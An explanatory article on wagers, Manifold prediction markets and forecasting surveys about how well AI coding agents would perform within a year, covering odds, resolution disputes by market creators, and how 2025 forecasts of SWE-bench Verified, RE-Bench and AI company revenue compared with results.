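# Betting on near-term AI coding capability: what bets about model performance within a year can and cannot show

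## How a bet on AI coding is put together

A bet on AI coding is an agreement between people who disagree about how well artificial intelligence (AI) will write software by a given date, often about a year away. They write down a claim that will turn out true or false, and when the date comes the loser pays the winner. Prediction markets are similar but involve more people, and public forecasts are similar but involve no payment. Forecasters and sceptics made a fair number of all three between 2024 and 2026, while AI systems were quickly getting better at programming.

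Such a bet usually stands in for a larger disagreement. One person thinks AI will replace most programmers within ten years, another thinks progress will level off long before that, and neither wants to wait to find out. So they look for a nearer question on which they expect different results. In *Tamay's Shortform*, Tamay Besiroglu described two people who disagree about a long-term question but bet on nothing because they can find no concrete disagreement that events will decide soon. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers with a long-running argument about how AI progress would unfold, did find one bet, on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. They also looked for disagreements among claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but according to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with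 Eliezer* (2022), they found no clean ones "that would resolve before the end of days". Coding is an easier place to look because new results appear every few weeks and a computer can check many of them.

In *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012), the economist Alex Tabarrok gave the standard reason to bet rather than just argue: a bet costs more to someone who is bluffing than to someone who means it, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief.

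### Some software terms

A model is a program that has been trained on a very large amount of text and code and can write both on request. Companies release models under names and version numbers, and the terms of a bet often have to specify which ones count. A coding agent is a model that can also edit files, run programs and respond to the results over many steps, so it can detect that its first attempt fails and try another.

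An automated test is a small program that runs a piece of software and checks the result. If the software adds up a shopping basket, the test might feed it two prices and check the total. Programmers rerun a project's tests after each change to see whether it broke anything. But code can pass every test and still be clumsy, or wrong in a case that nobody thought to test.

That is one reason projects also rely on people to review changes. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's source code, or codebase. A maintainer (someone responsible for the project) reviews it and either merges it into the codebase or rejects it.

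A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, consists of 500 real bug reports and change requests from Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A model's fix counts if it passes the project's tests. Some forecasts use a different measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete tasks of that length half the time.

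### The parts of a bet

In an invented example, Ana thinks coding agents will soon handle routine software repairs on their own, while Ben thinks they will still need a programmer working alongside them. In December 2026 they agree on the following terms.

| Part | What Ana and Ben write down |
|---|---|
| Claim | A coding agent that anyone can buy will fix at least 60 of 100 bugs, with one attempt at each and no human help |
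| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | Carla, a programmer whom both trust |
| Source of evidence | The first 100 bugs that users report to one named project in October 2027; a fix counts if it passes the project's automated tests |
| Stakes | Ana puts up $300, Ben puts up $100 |
| Odds | 3 to 1, the ratio of the two stakes |

The first four rows make up the resolution criteria, the written terms that specify which outcome settles the bet, who judges it and from what source. Small differences in wording can change who wins. "One attempt at each" matters because an agent with fifty attempts at a bug will fix more bugs than an agent with one. "Anyone can buy" excludes a model that a company has built and kept to itself. The table still gives Carla no instructions for a year in which the project shuts down or users report only 80 bugs.

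People who have tried to write such terms found it slow. From 2018 a column in *AI Magazine* collected bets between AI researchers. *The AI Bookie* (2018), its opening call, asked for predictions that a judge could settle "clearly and unambiguously", and discouraged bets too general to evaluate or too specific to one institution or person. Three years later the column's editors, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, reported that each full bet had taken several months to write. The writing often changed what the two sides disagreed about, and eventually their positions, so a bet can be useful before it is settled. The column had collected only three full bets in those three years, all of which the editors got by pressing people in person. One obstacle they named was that each bettor faced an even chance of a public "shaming".

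### From odds to a probability

Ana risks $300 to win $100. Let *p* be the chance that she wins. Her average gain from a bet like this is

*p* × $100 − (1 − *p*) × $300,

which comes to zero when *p* is 0.75. At a 75% chance of winning she breaks even; above it she expects a profit. This break-even chance is the implied probability of the bet, and the quick way to find it is to divide what a bettor stands to lose by the two stakes together: 300 / 400 = 75%. Philosophers call the same ratio the betting quotient, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. For Ben it is 100 / 400, or 25%.

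The bet shows only that Ana puts her chance of winning at 75% or more and that Ben puts it at 75% or less. Ana may privately think it is 95%, and Ben may also think she will probably win. If he puts her chance at 60%, he should still take the bet, because he expects to win $300 four times in ten and lose $100 six times in ten, an average gain of $60. If Ana then wins, Ben has lost money on an outcome he thought more likely than not. In the olympiad wager, the odds were against the AI succeeding. Christiano put the chance of a gold medal at 8% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be 16%, so on those numbers both men expected the AI to fail and were betting on how unlikely a success was.

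A bet can show more precisely what a bettor believes when the bettor will take either side. Tabarrok's example was Nate Silver, the election forecaster, who had offered a critic a bet on the 2012 US presidential election. If Silver believed his model's odds, then between 3 and 4 to 1 for Barack Obama, he should have been happy to let a coin toss decide which candidate to back at those odds. Philosophers in this tradition treat the price at which someone is indifferent between the two sides as that person's degree of belief.

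The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes several ways real bets fall short of this. People may bet to misrepresent what they think, refuse to bet at all, or have different prices for buying and selling the same bet. Money is also an uneven measure, because $300 means more to a poor person than to a rich one. A stake small enough to hurt nobody may be too small for anyone to think hard about.

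### Kinds of bet and forecast

Ana and Ben's bet is a private wager. Each risks the stake and, if the bet is public, some reputation, which may matter more than the money to a well-paid researcher. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Besiroglu and a co-author offered to bet at most $1,000 against the view that AI could become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Their stated purpose was to make their disagreement concrete. Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money, only how seriously each should take the other afterwards.

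Private bettors also risk the other side not paying. Jeff Kaufman's *Long Term Bets* discusses some remedies. One is to hand over the money in advance, which locks it up for the length of the bet. Another is to use Long Bets, a service of the Long Now Foundation, where both sides donate their stakes at the start and the foundation reviews the terms and settles disputes. The winner's chosen charity gets the original money and half of the investment returns. People who know each other probably don't need to give up that much to get a judge for a one-year bet.

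In a prediction market, a bettor trades with a crowd instead of a single opponent. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price works like the odds in a wager. On Manifold, they trade in a play-money currency called mana (M). Users get M1,000 free when they join and can buy more, but they cannot turn any of it back into cash, so they mostly risk their standing on the site. At a price of 75%, a trader pays M75 for a return of M100 if the event happens. Anyone can open a question, and the person who opens it normally decides the outcome and may use personal judgement, although moderators can overrule the decision in exceptional circumstances. Traders on a question such as "Will AI be a good programmer by December?" are therefore betting partly on one stranger's opinion of good programming.

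Traders in a cash market can lose real money. In *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, the law firm Dechert gives the example of someone who pays $0.75 for a contract on whether more than eight inches of snow will fall on New York on a certain day. With a payout of $1, the buyer risks 75 cents to win 25, the same odds as Ana's. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these markets in the United States. Its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) put the 2025 volume on CFTC-registered markets at more than $25 billion across all subjects.

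*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) shows that in a broad class of models, a market price is usually close to the traders' mean belief. The gap depends on how averse the traders are to risk and how much their beliefs differ. A price of 75% can therefore come from a crowd in which some people think 50% and others 95%. On long questions, a wrong price can also stay wrong for a while, because traders can earn more on questions that close sooner. One trader in a Manifold market on the olympiad question thought the price was far too high and bet it down from 58% to 40%, but complained that the bet would mostly just tie up funds. A one-year deadline reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

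In a forecasting survey, the organisers ask many people for a probability or a date and combine the answers. Unlike a bet, a survey has no opposing side. The forecasting site Metaculus does something similar with questions that stay open for years. One of them, *When will an AI be able to solve over 80%...* (2021), asks for the date on which an AI will solve more than 80% of contest-standard programming problems at the first attempt. When 140 people had answered, their combined median was April 2027, and they gave the event a 75% chance of happening by November 2029. Participants in such exercises risk only their time and their record for accuracy, if anyone keeps one.

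The last type is the public prediction without a stake, in which an author says what will happen and nobody takes the other side. The author risks only reputation, and only to the extent that the prediction is precise enough for a reader to check. "AI will get much better at coding this year" is so vague that it puts almost nothing at risk. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which publishes the time horizon measurements, risked more in January 2026. She gave a median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with high and low estimates. By February, she was already calling her software forecasts "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

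### Two questions to ask of any result

The terms of a bet may not capture what the parties disagreed about. If the agent in Ana and Ben's bet fixes 63 bugs, Ana wins, but Ben might reasonably object that a maintainer would have rejected half of those fixes, so the project still needs its programmers, as he had argued all along. They could have counted only merged pull requests, but then the result would depend on how patient the maintainers were with machine-written code. Looking for something to bet on can itself cause this problem. A participant in the discussion *Is it “inhabiting the other’s hypothesis” vs. “finding something to bet on”?* warned of a "streetlight effect", in which people look only where a disagreement is easy to turn into a test.

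The olympiad wager shows how hard it is to close the gap in advance. Soon after Christiano posted the terms, a commenter who had sat on the jury of a similar contest pointed out that special-purpose software could solve certain kinds of olympiad problem. In a lucky year, such as 2015, a program might score 35 of the 42 points that way without coming close to solving the hardest problem. It could then have won a gold medal without the general reasoning ability that made the question interesting. When OpenAI announced a gold-medal score in July 2025, one reader thought it came close to the standards of the bet but did not yet meet them, while another thought it qualified.

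How strongly a bet's result counts as evidence about the underlying trend depends as much on the size of the disagreement as on who won. Christiano proposed that a gold medal should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, because Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability (16% against 8%). Without a gold medal, Christiano's relative weight should rise by a factor of only about 1.1, the ratio of 92% to 84%. These are likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable an outcome is under one hypothesis than under another. A commenter thought even these shifts were far too large and would have moved by about 5% and 0.5%. Christiano largely conceded the point, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought very carefully about the olympiad.

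The economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 14 of his settled bets when he wrote Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows*, agrees that most single bets prove little. He trusts betting records instead, arguing that someone who wins ten out of ten bets almost certainly has better judgement than their opponents. That seems right for bets on unrelated subjects, but bets on AI coding within a single year are closely related. One strong model released in the spring can settle ten of them in the same direction, so someone who wins all ten has been right about little more than one thing.

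## Two prediction markets on AI doing a programmer's work, with opposite results

Bets on the same year's technology can resolve differently. On Manifold, a market on whether AI agents would write small features for one team of programmers resolved YES in July 2025. Another, on whether AI could do the work of an entry-level programmer, resolved NO six months later, after the agents had improved.

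### Small features for one team

James Grugett, a co-founder of Manifold, opened the market *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us...* in mid-2024 with a one-year deadline. "Us" was the small team that built Manifold's website, and a feature could be something like a button for deleting a comment. Grugett would describe the change he wanted in a paragraph or so, an agent would turn that into a pull request, and he would review it and leave only a few comments before merging it. The whole process had to take less than 30 minutes and work "fairly reliably".

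Grugett had tried it the day before, and it failed. He wrote on his blog that he had posted a request for a change on Manifold's public codebase and tagged MentatBot, a coding agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o by a start-up called Mentat. The pull request looked impressive until he read it closely and found something slightly wrong with nearly every change. MentatBot had written a helper function but never called it, edited some files it should have left alone, and introduced type errors (mismatches between kinds of data, which a checking program detects) that it could not fix.

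The market was a proxy for a much larger forecast. In the same post, Grugett proposed five levels of automation for programming. At level I, AI completes lines of code; at level II, it writes whole functions; and at level III, a person guides it through whole features. He thought level II was the state of the art in 2024. He expected level III to cut three hours of concentrated work to 15 minutes, and AI to make software start-ups ten times faster within one or two years. He gave level III a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 75% chance within two.

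Some traders were less hopeful. Grugett had told them that "fairly reliably" meant 90% of the time. One trader put the chance of that at about 30%, because the best agents were then solving only about 20% of SWE-bench tasks. Another thought the question too subjective to bet much on, since expectations would rise at least as fast as the agents' abilities. Someone else predicted a "controversial resolution", then corrected this to "a controversial yes resolution".

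The price was nevertheless well above Grugett's own 50%. It was 72% after OpenAI released its o1 models in the autumn of 2024, and one trader was surprised that the release had not moved it. It later reached 80%, and was still there when another trader complained that agents were already building small features for them almost every day. During the trials before the deadline, a trader bought YES at 93%.

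### The tests and the YES

Grugett built the first version of his own coding agent at a hackathon on 4 July 2024. It became a product called Codebuff, and he left Manifold to run the company behind it. One trader objected that the market had seemed to be about general agents from other companies, and that the odds were very different if the judge was designing an agent himself, presumably with Manifold's code in mind. Grugett replied that he would try to raise the bar if his agent turned out to be unusually good on that code. He also allowed a little back-and-forth within the 30 minutes, and let programmers write background documentation for the agent as long as it did not explain how to make the particular change.

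In 2025 ian, a Manifold developer and the largest holder of YES, offered to run some tests. CalibratedNeutral, a trader with a lot of mana at stake, asked for someone with less at stake to do the judging, and ian agreed. Meanwhile, people tried agents on Manifold's code and posted many results on Grugett's market.

In one trial, ian asked the agent in Cursor, a code editor, for a way for moderators to delete spam comments. The request took a minute to write, the agent worked for five minutes, and testing took another five to ten. The agent changed nine files and about 200 lines. In another trial, Cursor's agent made a good start on a minimum-bet filter for a list of trades in five minutes, and finished it in under 20 after one more instruction. An agent also produced a pull request with a type error from two prompts in less than ten minutes. ian thought one more prompt would fix the error.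 CalibratedNeutral pointed out that the 30 minutes had already run out, and ian replied that they had stopped paying attention.

When the market closed, Grugett ran one test. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which he considered the best apart from his own, and ran it on his new company's code rather than Manifold's. He asked for a new agent template, a small addition to a system in which several agents work together. Claude Code produced it, and he resolved the market YES on 4 July 2025.

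In explaining the result, he wrote that agents consistently succeeded at small features after one or two rounds of human feedback, but usually did not complete larger tasks satisfactorily if these needed significant design. Even for small features, their code was often wordier than an expert's, with duplication or a new way of doing something the codebase already had a common pattern for.

A trader, VitorBosshard, was surprised by the YES resolution because an agent template sounded more like a snippet of code than a change to a working product, which would make it level II on Grugett's scale. Grugett agreed that one could argue either side, but pointed to the spam-comment feature. VitorBosshard then looked through the other comments and accepted that they contained several complete features. Nobody answered the trader who asked whether it still counted if they ended up rewriting most of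 the code.

The final test alone is weak evidence of a 90% success rate. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is only 1.8 times as likely to pass a single test as one that succeeds half the time (0.9 / 0.5). Distinguishing 90% from 70% takes more tests. A 70% agent has a 24% chance of passing four in a row, and its chance of a perfect record doesn't fall below 5% until the ninth test. The trials on Manifold's code don't provide the missing evidence, because the largest YES holder supplied some of the best examples and nobody counted the failed attempts.

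Grugett had months of daily experience with coding agents, and he probably relied on that more than on the test. But his experience was mixed. In a blog post written a year after the hackathon, he reported that defects in Codebuff had made roughly 5–10% of tasks fail even after a major repair. Claude Code may not have shared those defects, but a 90% standard allows only 10% of tasks to fail for any reason. YES still seems the better answer to the question as most people would read it. It is less clear whether the agents met the 90% standard, and the test did not measure whether start-ups were working ten times faster.

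### An entry-level coder

The Manifold user vluzko opened *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* as a long-range forecast, almost four years before it resolved. By 2025, it had become a bet on AI progress within a single year.

To count, an AI had to be able to take a task in ordinary language, such as an email or a bug report, and go through what vluzko called the full "just out of undergrad" coding loop. This meant making its own copy of the code, editing it, writing tests, submitting pull requests, and going back and forth with managers about testing and requirements. Several models could share the work, and people could build tools to support them.

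These terms list the steps of a job without specifying how well the AI must perform them. A trader asked about this early on and suggested that someone could already build a bad version. In reply, vluzko wrote "As well as an entry-level coder" and added that the most straightforward route to YES would be tech companies starting to use AI for entry-level work. Another trader found that nebulous, and expected that companies would probably have such systems but that they would work imperfectly and help existing staff get more done, not replace them one for one.

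In March 2025 Isaac King, another trader, asked for more clarity, writing that existing AIs could already do this, just not very well. In response, vluzko wrote only that "existing AIs cannot already replace entry-level coders". Manifold's software then added an AI-written summary of the reply to the terms, under the heading "Existing AIs Exclusion", which turned a remark about what AI could do in March into a rule. The summary defined existing AIs as current models "available at the time of resolution". Read literally, the rule made YES impossible, because any AI good enough to count in December 2025 would also have been available then.

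Traders evidently didn't read it that way, because vluzko's market traded at 72% at one point after the summary appeared. Late in the market's run, the price had fallen to 25%. Part of that fall would have happened without any bad news about AI, because each month without a YES left less time for one before the deadline. Some traders also thought the agents still couldn't do part of the job. One who had bought M2,500 of NO called the back-and-forth with managers "a deceptively high bar".

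King had meanwhile spent more than $200 trying to get Claude, Anthropic's model, to build one of his projects. Claude failed, although King thought anyone he would want to hire could have done the task easily. The trader AdamK replied that this was the wrong comparison, and asked King to consider instead American computer science graduates of 2019 who had found full-time programming jobs within a year. AdamK thought 80% was "a very, very generous upper bound" on the share of them who could have met King's full specification in under 80 hours of work, with about as much feedback as he had given Claude.

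That number is a guess, but AdamK was right about whom to compare Claude with. The market's terms referred only to someone just out of university, whereas the people King would want to hire are better than average. If 60% of new graduates would have completed the project, 40% would have failed it, so a single failure by Claude is weak evidence that it was worse than a typical graduate and no evidence that it was as good.

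On 6 January 2026 vluzko resolved the market NO, writing that it felt "incredibly close" and might happen the next year. But it was not useful, vluzko wrote, to give Claude Code as much work as a junior developer would get and then just review the output.

AdamK thought this was a mistake and that traders should have had a chance to discuss it first. AdamK had asked AI research tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, met the terms when it ran in Claude Code with suitable connections to other software. All three answers supported YES, Google's with some hesitation. AdamK also argued that "just out of undergrad" was not a strict standard, that a median new graduate was probably no better than the best AI set-up, and that the terms did not include usefulness to vluzko.

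vluzko replied that the question was meant to be whether someone would be indifferent between an AI and a new entry-level coder, and that traders had had almost four years to ask for clarification. The market price was also consistent with NO, so vluzko saw no good reason to stop for a discussion. AdamK answered that traders shouldn't have to ask a judge to apply the written terms.

AdamK and vluzko each had a point about the wording. An agent in late 2025 could copy code, edit it, write tests and submit a pull request, so the terms favoured AdamK on most of the listed steps. But long before, vluzko had told traders in the comments that the AI must be as good as an entry-level coder, and the final reason for NO is close to that. Somebody who read only the terms would have missed this. The appeal to the market price is weaker, because traders were betting on what vluzko would decide, and a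 low price may only show that they had guessed vluzko's standard correctly.

### A 2,000-line program

A smaller market had much more detailed terms but still ran into trouble. In December 2024, Manifold user Logan Zoellner opened *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able...*, a market on whether an AI could write a "sophisticated" program of at least 2,000 lines. Zoellner had to be able to use the model for less than $50. The model would receive a plain-English design document of up to 3,000 words and write the entire program without human help. The program needed several user interfaces, a database and several processes running at once, and it had to combine the output of several cutting-edge AI models, at least one of them less than 30 days old.

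One trader bought YES and suggested that AI could probably do this already, given a good document and "many attempts". Zoellner objected that many attempts almost certainly broke the rule against human intervention. But the terms allowed unlimited attempts, as long as the AI itself picked the program that worked.

That condition matters because a model that nearly always fails could pass if a person chose among its tries. If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. When the AI has to choose, it must also be able to recognise a correct program, and the trader accepted that the AI would need to be reliable or have some way to check its own work.

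Other traders found a gap in the rule. Someone could refine a prompt over many failed attempts, then paste the final version into a fresh window and present it as a first try. Zoellner would not accept such a prompt, but the user EggSyntax pointed out that nobody could see the earlier attempts. Zoellner promised to use professional judgement and doubted that the gap would matter with so little at stake.

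Zoellner also reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's model from the spring of 2025, could consistently write about 250 lines before it began to make basic syntax errors and ignore instructions. That was three doublings short of 2,000 lines. The price on Manifold was 53% that spring and had dropped to 12% later that year, so traders by then expected a NO.

### The creator as judge

Grugett, vluzko and Zoellner each judged a market they had opened themselves. Grugett and his Manifold co-founders chose this arrangement deliberately, and their launch post listed it among the main differences from existing prediction markets, which focused on objective criteria. According to Manifold's early documentation, creators who can use their own judgement can ask about less objective or even personal matters, such as whether they will enjoy the metaverse. Creators also earned a commission on the trading,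 and the founders expected traders to favour creators who judged well.

At first Manifold did not enforce resolutions. Its FAQ's answer to what happens if a creator resolves a market incorrectly began with "Nothing." Manifold later gave moderators the power to step in, with guidance on balancing the creator's autonomy against speed and clarity. A creator could also resolve a market to a percentage. If a market resolved to 75%, people who had bought YES for less than that would usually make a profit. Grugett thought he had to choose between YES and NO.

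Grugett recalled that when he first described letting people trade in a market and then judge it, almost everyone thought it was crazy, including partners at the start-up investor Y Combinator. He thinks the system largely works, and he advises anyone who disagrees with a resolution to stop betting in that judge's markets. This puts some pressure on creators who run many markets, but it does little to protect traders on a single long-running question, where they may learn the judge's real standard only when they lose. In the discussion of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a member of Manifold's team defended letting creators judge their own markets but acknowledged that it was turning some users away.

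The judge also changes what a price means. Suppose a trader is 95% sure that agents can write small features reliably. The trader thinks the judge would recognise this with a probability of 80%, and would say YES with a probability of 20% even if the agents fell short. The chance of a YES is then

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

A price near 80% can therefore come from people who are almost certain about the technology but unsure how the judge will rule. This may be why Grugett's market stayed at 80% while traders reported that agents were already doing the work.

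In a talk at Manifold's 2024 conference, Grugett had suggested AI judges as a remedy. He expected them to be cheap and impartial, whereas a person might be ill that day or misread the evidence. AdamK's appeal to three AI tools was a small, imperfect trial of the idea, because AdamK had written the prompt and one of the tools was assessing its own maker's product. More detail in the terms would have helped any judge, human or AI, because the dispute was mostly about how good a new graduate is.

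### Where the two answers came from

The technology can't explain the difference, since the NO came later and Claude Code featured in both decisions.

| | Small features | Entry-level coder |
|---|---|---|
| Work | One small change at a time | A new graduate's whole coding job, including discussions with managers |
| Standard | 90% success, in under 30 minutes each | As good as an entry-level coder |
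| What the judge went by | One feature for the judge's own company, other people's trials and daily use | Whether it was useful to give Claude Code a junior developer's workload |
| Result | YES, 4 July 2025 | NO, 6 January 2026 |

The two judges hardly disagreed about what the agents could do. Grugett thought the agents managed small features and usually failed at larger ones. vluzko thought they came very close to doing a junior developer's work but were not quite worth handing it to. If the judges had swapped questions, they might well have given each other's answers. In a blog post from around the time of his YES, Grugett was still predicting that agents would "close the loop" by trying out the product and committing their changes without help, and that they would learn on the job. New graduates already do these things, so he would presumably have resolved vluzko's market NO that July.

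An agent's success rate on single tasks doesn't directly show how well it would do a job. If an agent gets 90% of small features right, and a junior developer's fortnight contains ten of them, the agent has only a 35% chance of getting all ten right (0.9¹⁰), and somebody has to find any mistakes. That added little work for Grugett, because he was going to review each change anyway. It matters more to someone who hopes to hand over a batch of work without checking it. New graduates make mistakes too, but they can ask a manager what a vague request means before they build the wrong thing.

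The NO result also doesn't show that junior programmers' jobs were safe. One trader in vluzko's market argued that some of those jobs had already disappeared because a senior developer with an agent could do all the work a business would have needed a junior for, with no extra effort. An employer can stop hiring juniors for that reason even if no AI completes vluzko's loop.

The judge's own code also mattered. Grugett thought agents worked reliably on "an app like Manifold", which he described as just a web app with a server and a database. A year earlier, a trader in his market had expected outstanding successes on features that followed a common pattern, but broken pull requests in codebases that went "off the beaten path". A team with unusual code could have run Grugett's test with the same agent and resolved it NO. Zoellner's market had a similar bias in the other direction. Zoellner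 said the program had to combine several AI models because most of Zoellner's own projects did. EggSyntax, whose projects rarely did, thought this requirement made the problem harder.

Finally, all three creators kept explaining their terms after people had bet on them. Grugett's 90% made YES harder to reach, while his allowance for documentation and back-and-forth made it easier, and traders who had bought earlier could only sell or accept the new reading. Manifold's AI-written summaries made this worse. Soon after opening the 2,000-line market, Zoellner commented that the limit should go up to "3000 words/500 lines". The summary turned this into a requirement for at least 500 lines of code and placed it below the original requirement for 2,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 250 lines were one doubling short of 500 and three short of 2,000.

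## Forecasts of coding benchmark scores for the end of 2025

Traders in the Manifold markets had to guess how one person would rate an agent's work. A forecast of a benchmark score leaves less to guess, because anyone can look up the score at the deadline. At the end of 2024, when people were arguing about whether AI progress was about to stall, the website AI Digest used its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* to ask people for the best scores AI would reach on five benchmarks by 31 December 2025. The survey also had questions on risk, revenue and public opinion. Two of the benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems from METR.

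Nobody staked any money. The organisers kept individual answers private by default, but people who scored well could appear on a public leaderboard.

### Who answered, and what they knew

The 421 respondents were far from representative of programmers. Epoch AI, a research group that wrote up the results with the organisers, reports that most of them came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

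People with other backgrounds can instead underestimate progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, another programming benchmark. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that survey closed.

AI Digest's survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Partway through, OpenAI announced o3, which had much higher reported scores than earlier models. The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the organisers' May 2025 report by Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, noted that this was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who responded before the announcement. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress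 in 2026*, 138 of the people in the final ranking answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

The survey at first gave 55% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, and the organisers later updated it to include o3's 71.7%. Some respondents still started from 55% in their written reasons. The median forecast therefore combines extrapolations from two different starting points.

### How the two benchmarks are scored

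Each SWE-bench Verified task has two sets of tests, according to Epoch AI's review of the benchmark. One set failed before the original fix and should pass after it, and the other passed before the fix and should still pass. A model solves a task only if it passes both sets, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

The number of attempts matters, as it did in Zoellner's market. Binksmith and colleagues accepted only scores from a single attempt at each task, because a programmer working on a real issue can't check a fix against the hidden tests and try again. This excluded o3's 71.7%, which they describe as the best of five attempts. The best score under their rule at the end of December 2024 was 62%.

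RE-Bench has seven open-ended tasks and no pass mark. The tasks include making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip and fine-tuning GPT-2, an old language model. The model being tested gets starting code and tries to improve it. On each task, the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. The benchmark score is the average over the tasks, so a model that beats the reference solutions scores more than 1. When METR gave skilled engineers eight hours per task, the median engineer scored 0.66 and one at the 90th percentile scored 1.22.

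The organisers did allow repeated attempts on this benchmark, as long as the total cost stayed below what people would charge for the same work. In one of the best results of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 128 half-hour attempts at each task, and only the best attempt counted.

| Question | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
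| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The RE-Bench forecast nearly matched the reported score of 1.13, but that score is uncertain because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, but neither had a score. The two missing tasks could also change the result, because some tasks have much more room for improvement than others. The survey materials estimated the highest achievable score on each task at between 1.25 and 2.53, with an average of 1.82. Depending on which two tasks are missing, the average ceiling for the other five ranges from 1.54 to 2.03. A score of 1.13 on five tasks might easily have been 1.0 or 1.3 on all seven.

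### Why the SWE-bench forecast was too high

The median respondent expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 80.9%. How bad this miss was depends on the starting score. From 71.7%, the median forecast implied a gain of about 16 points, compared with an actual gain of 9. If the starting score is instead 62%, which was allowed under the organisers' own rule, the forecast gain was 26 points and the actual gain was 19.

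The forecasting error looks smaller when measured in time. *SWE-bench Verified*, a table of reported scores from There's AI For That, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% on 16 April 2026. The median respondent's forecast, made roughly a year ahead, was therefore about four months early.

Epoch AI reviewed respondents' reasons for expecting such high scores. Some thought the tasks suited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Others pointed out that companies were training their models to do well on this benchmark in particular, since Anthropic often put it first in its announcements. A third argument was that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, rising quickly through the middle range before levelling off near the top, and that 72% was on the steep part.

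Epoch AI's author thought all of these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that the score wasn't closer to 90%. Flawed tasks didn't seem to explain the gap, because earlier reviews had estimated that 5–10% of tasks were flawed. In Epoch AI's own runs, 87% of the tasks had been solved at least once by some model. The gap might instead have come from each model still failing on some problems, or from chance. The author concluded that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much because of the miss.

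The intervals people gave support this. Respondents could add one that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the 146 valid intervals contained the result, so respondents allowed for about the right amount of error, or perhaps slightly too much. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* put the same questions to a separate group, whose forecasts leaned in a similar direction. They expected 89.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 1.25 on RE-Bench, though only 12 people had answered each question.

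### Short and long timelines

Expecting human-level AI by 2030 is known as having short timelines. If a one-year benchmark forecast were a good test of that view, the people who held it should have forecast clearly better or worse than everyone else.

On the benchmark questions, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Their mean scores were −0.014 and +0.059 respectively, a tiny gap given that individual scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. The *p*-value was 0.39, which means that if the groups did not really differ, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

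The short-timelines group tended to forecast higher scores, but a person can have long timelines and still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is over how much a high benchmark score shows about AI's ability to replace people, and a score of 81% or even 95% on SWE-bench Verified wouldn't settle that.

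Respondents with later timelines forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those with earlier ones. That is a good reason not to conclude from the group's roughly correct forecasts that the world was on track for its median date of 2030, an inference AI Futures Project noted one might naively make. But nine in ten respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, so the "long" group contained few people as sceptical as Erdil.

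### Revenue went the other way

The revenue question was meant to track the economic value of AI, and respondents' forecasts were much too low. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue times twelve) to be $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained that figure.

Part of the error came from an outdated starting value. The survey's $4.7 billion baseline used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI estimates that the companies' revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by December. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

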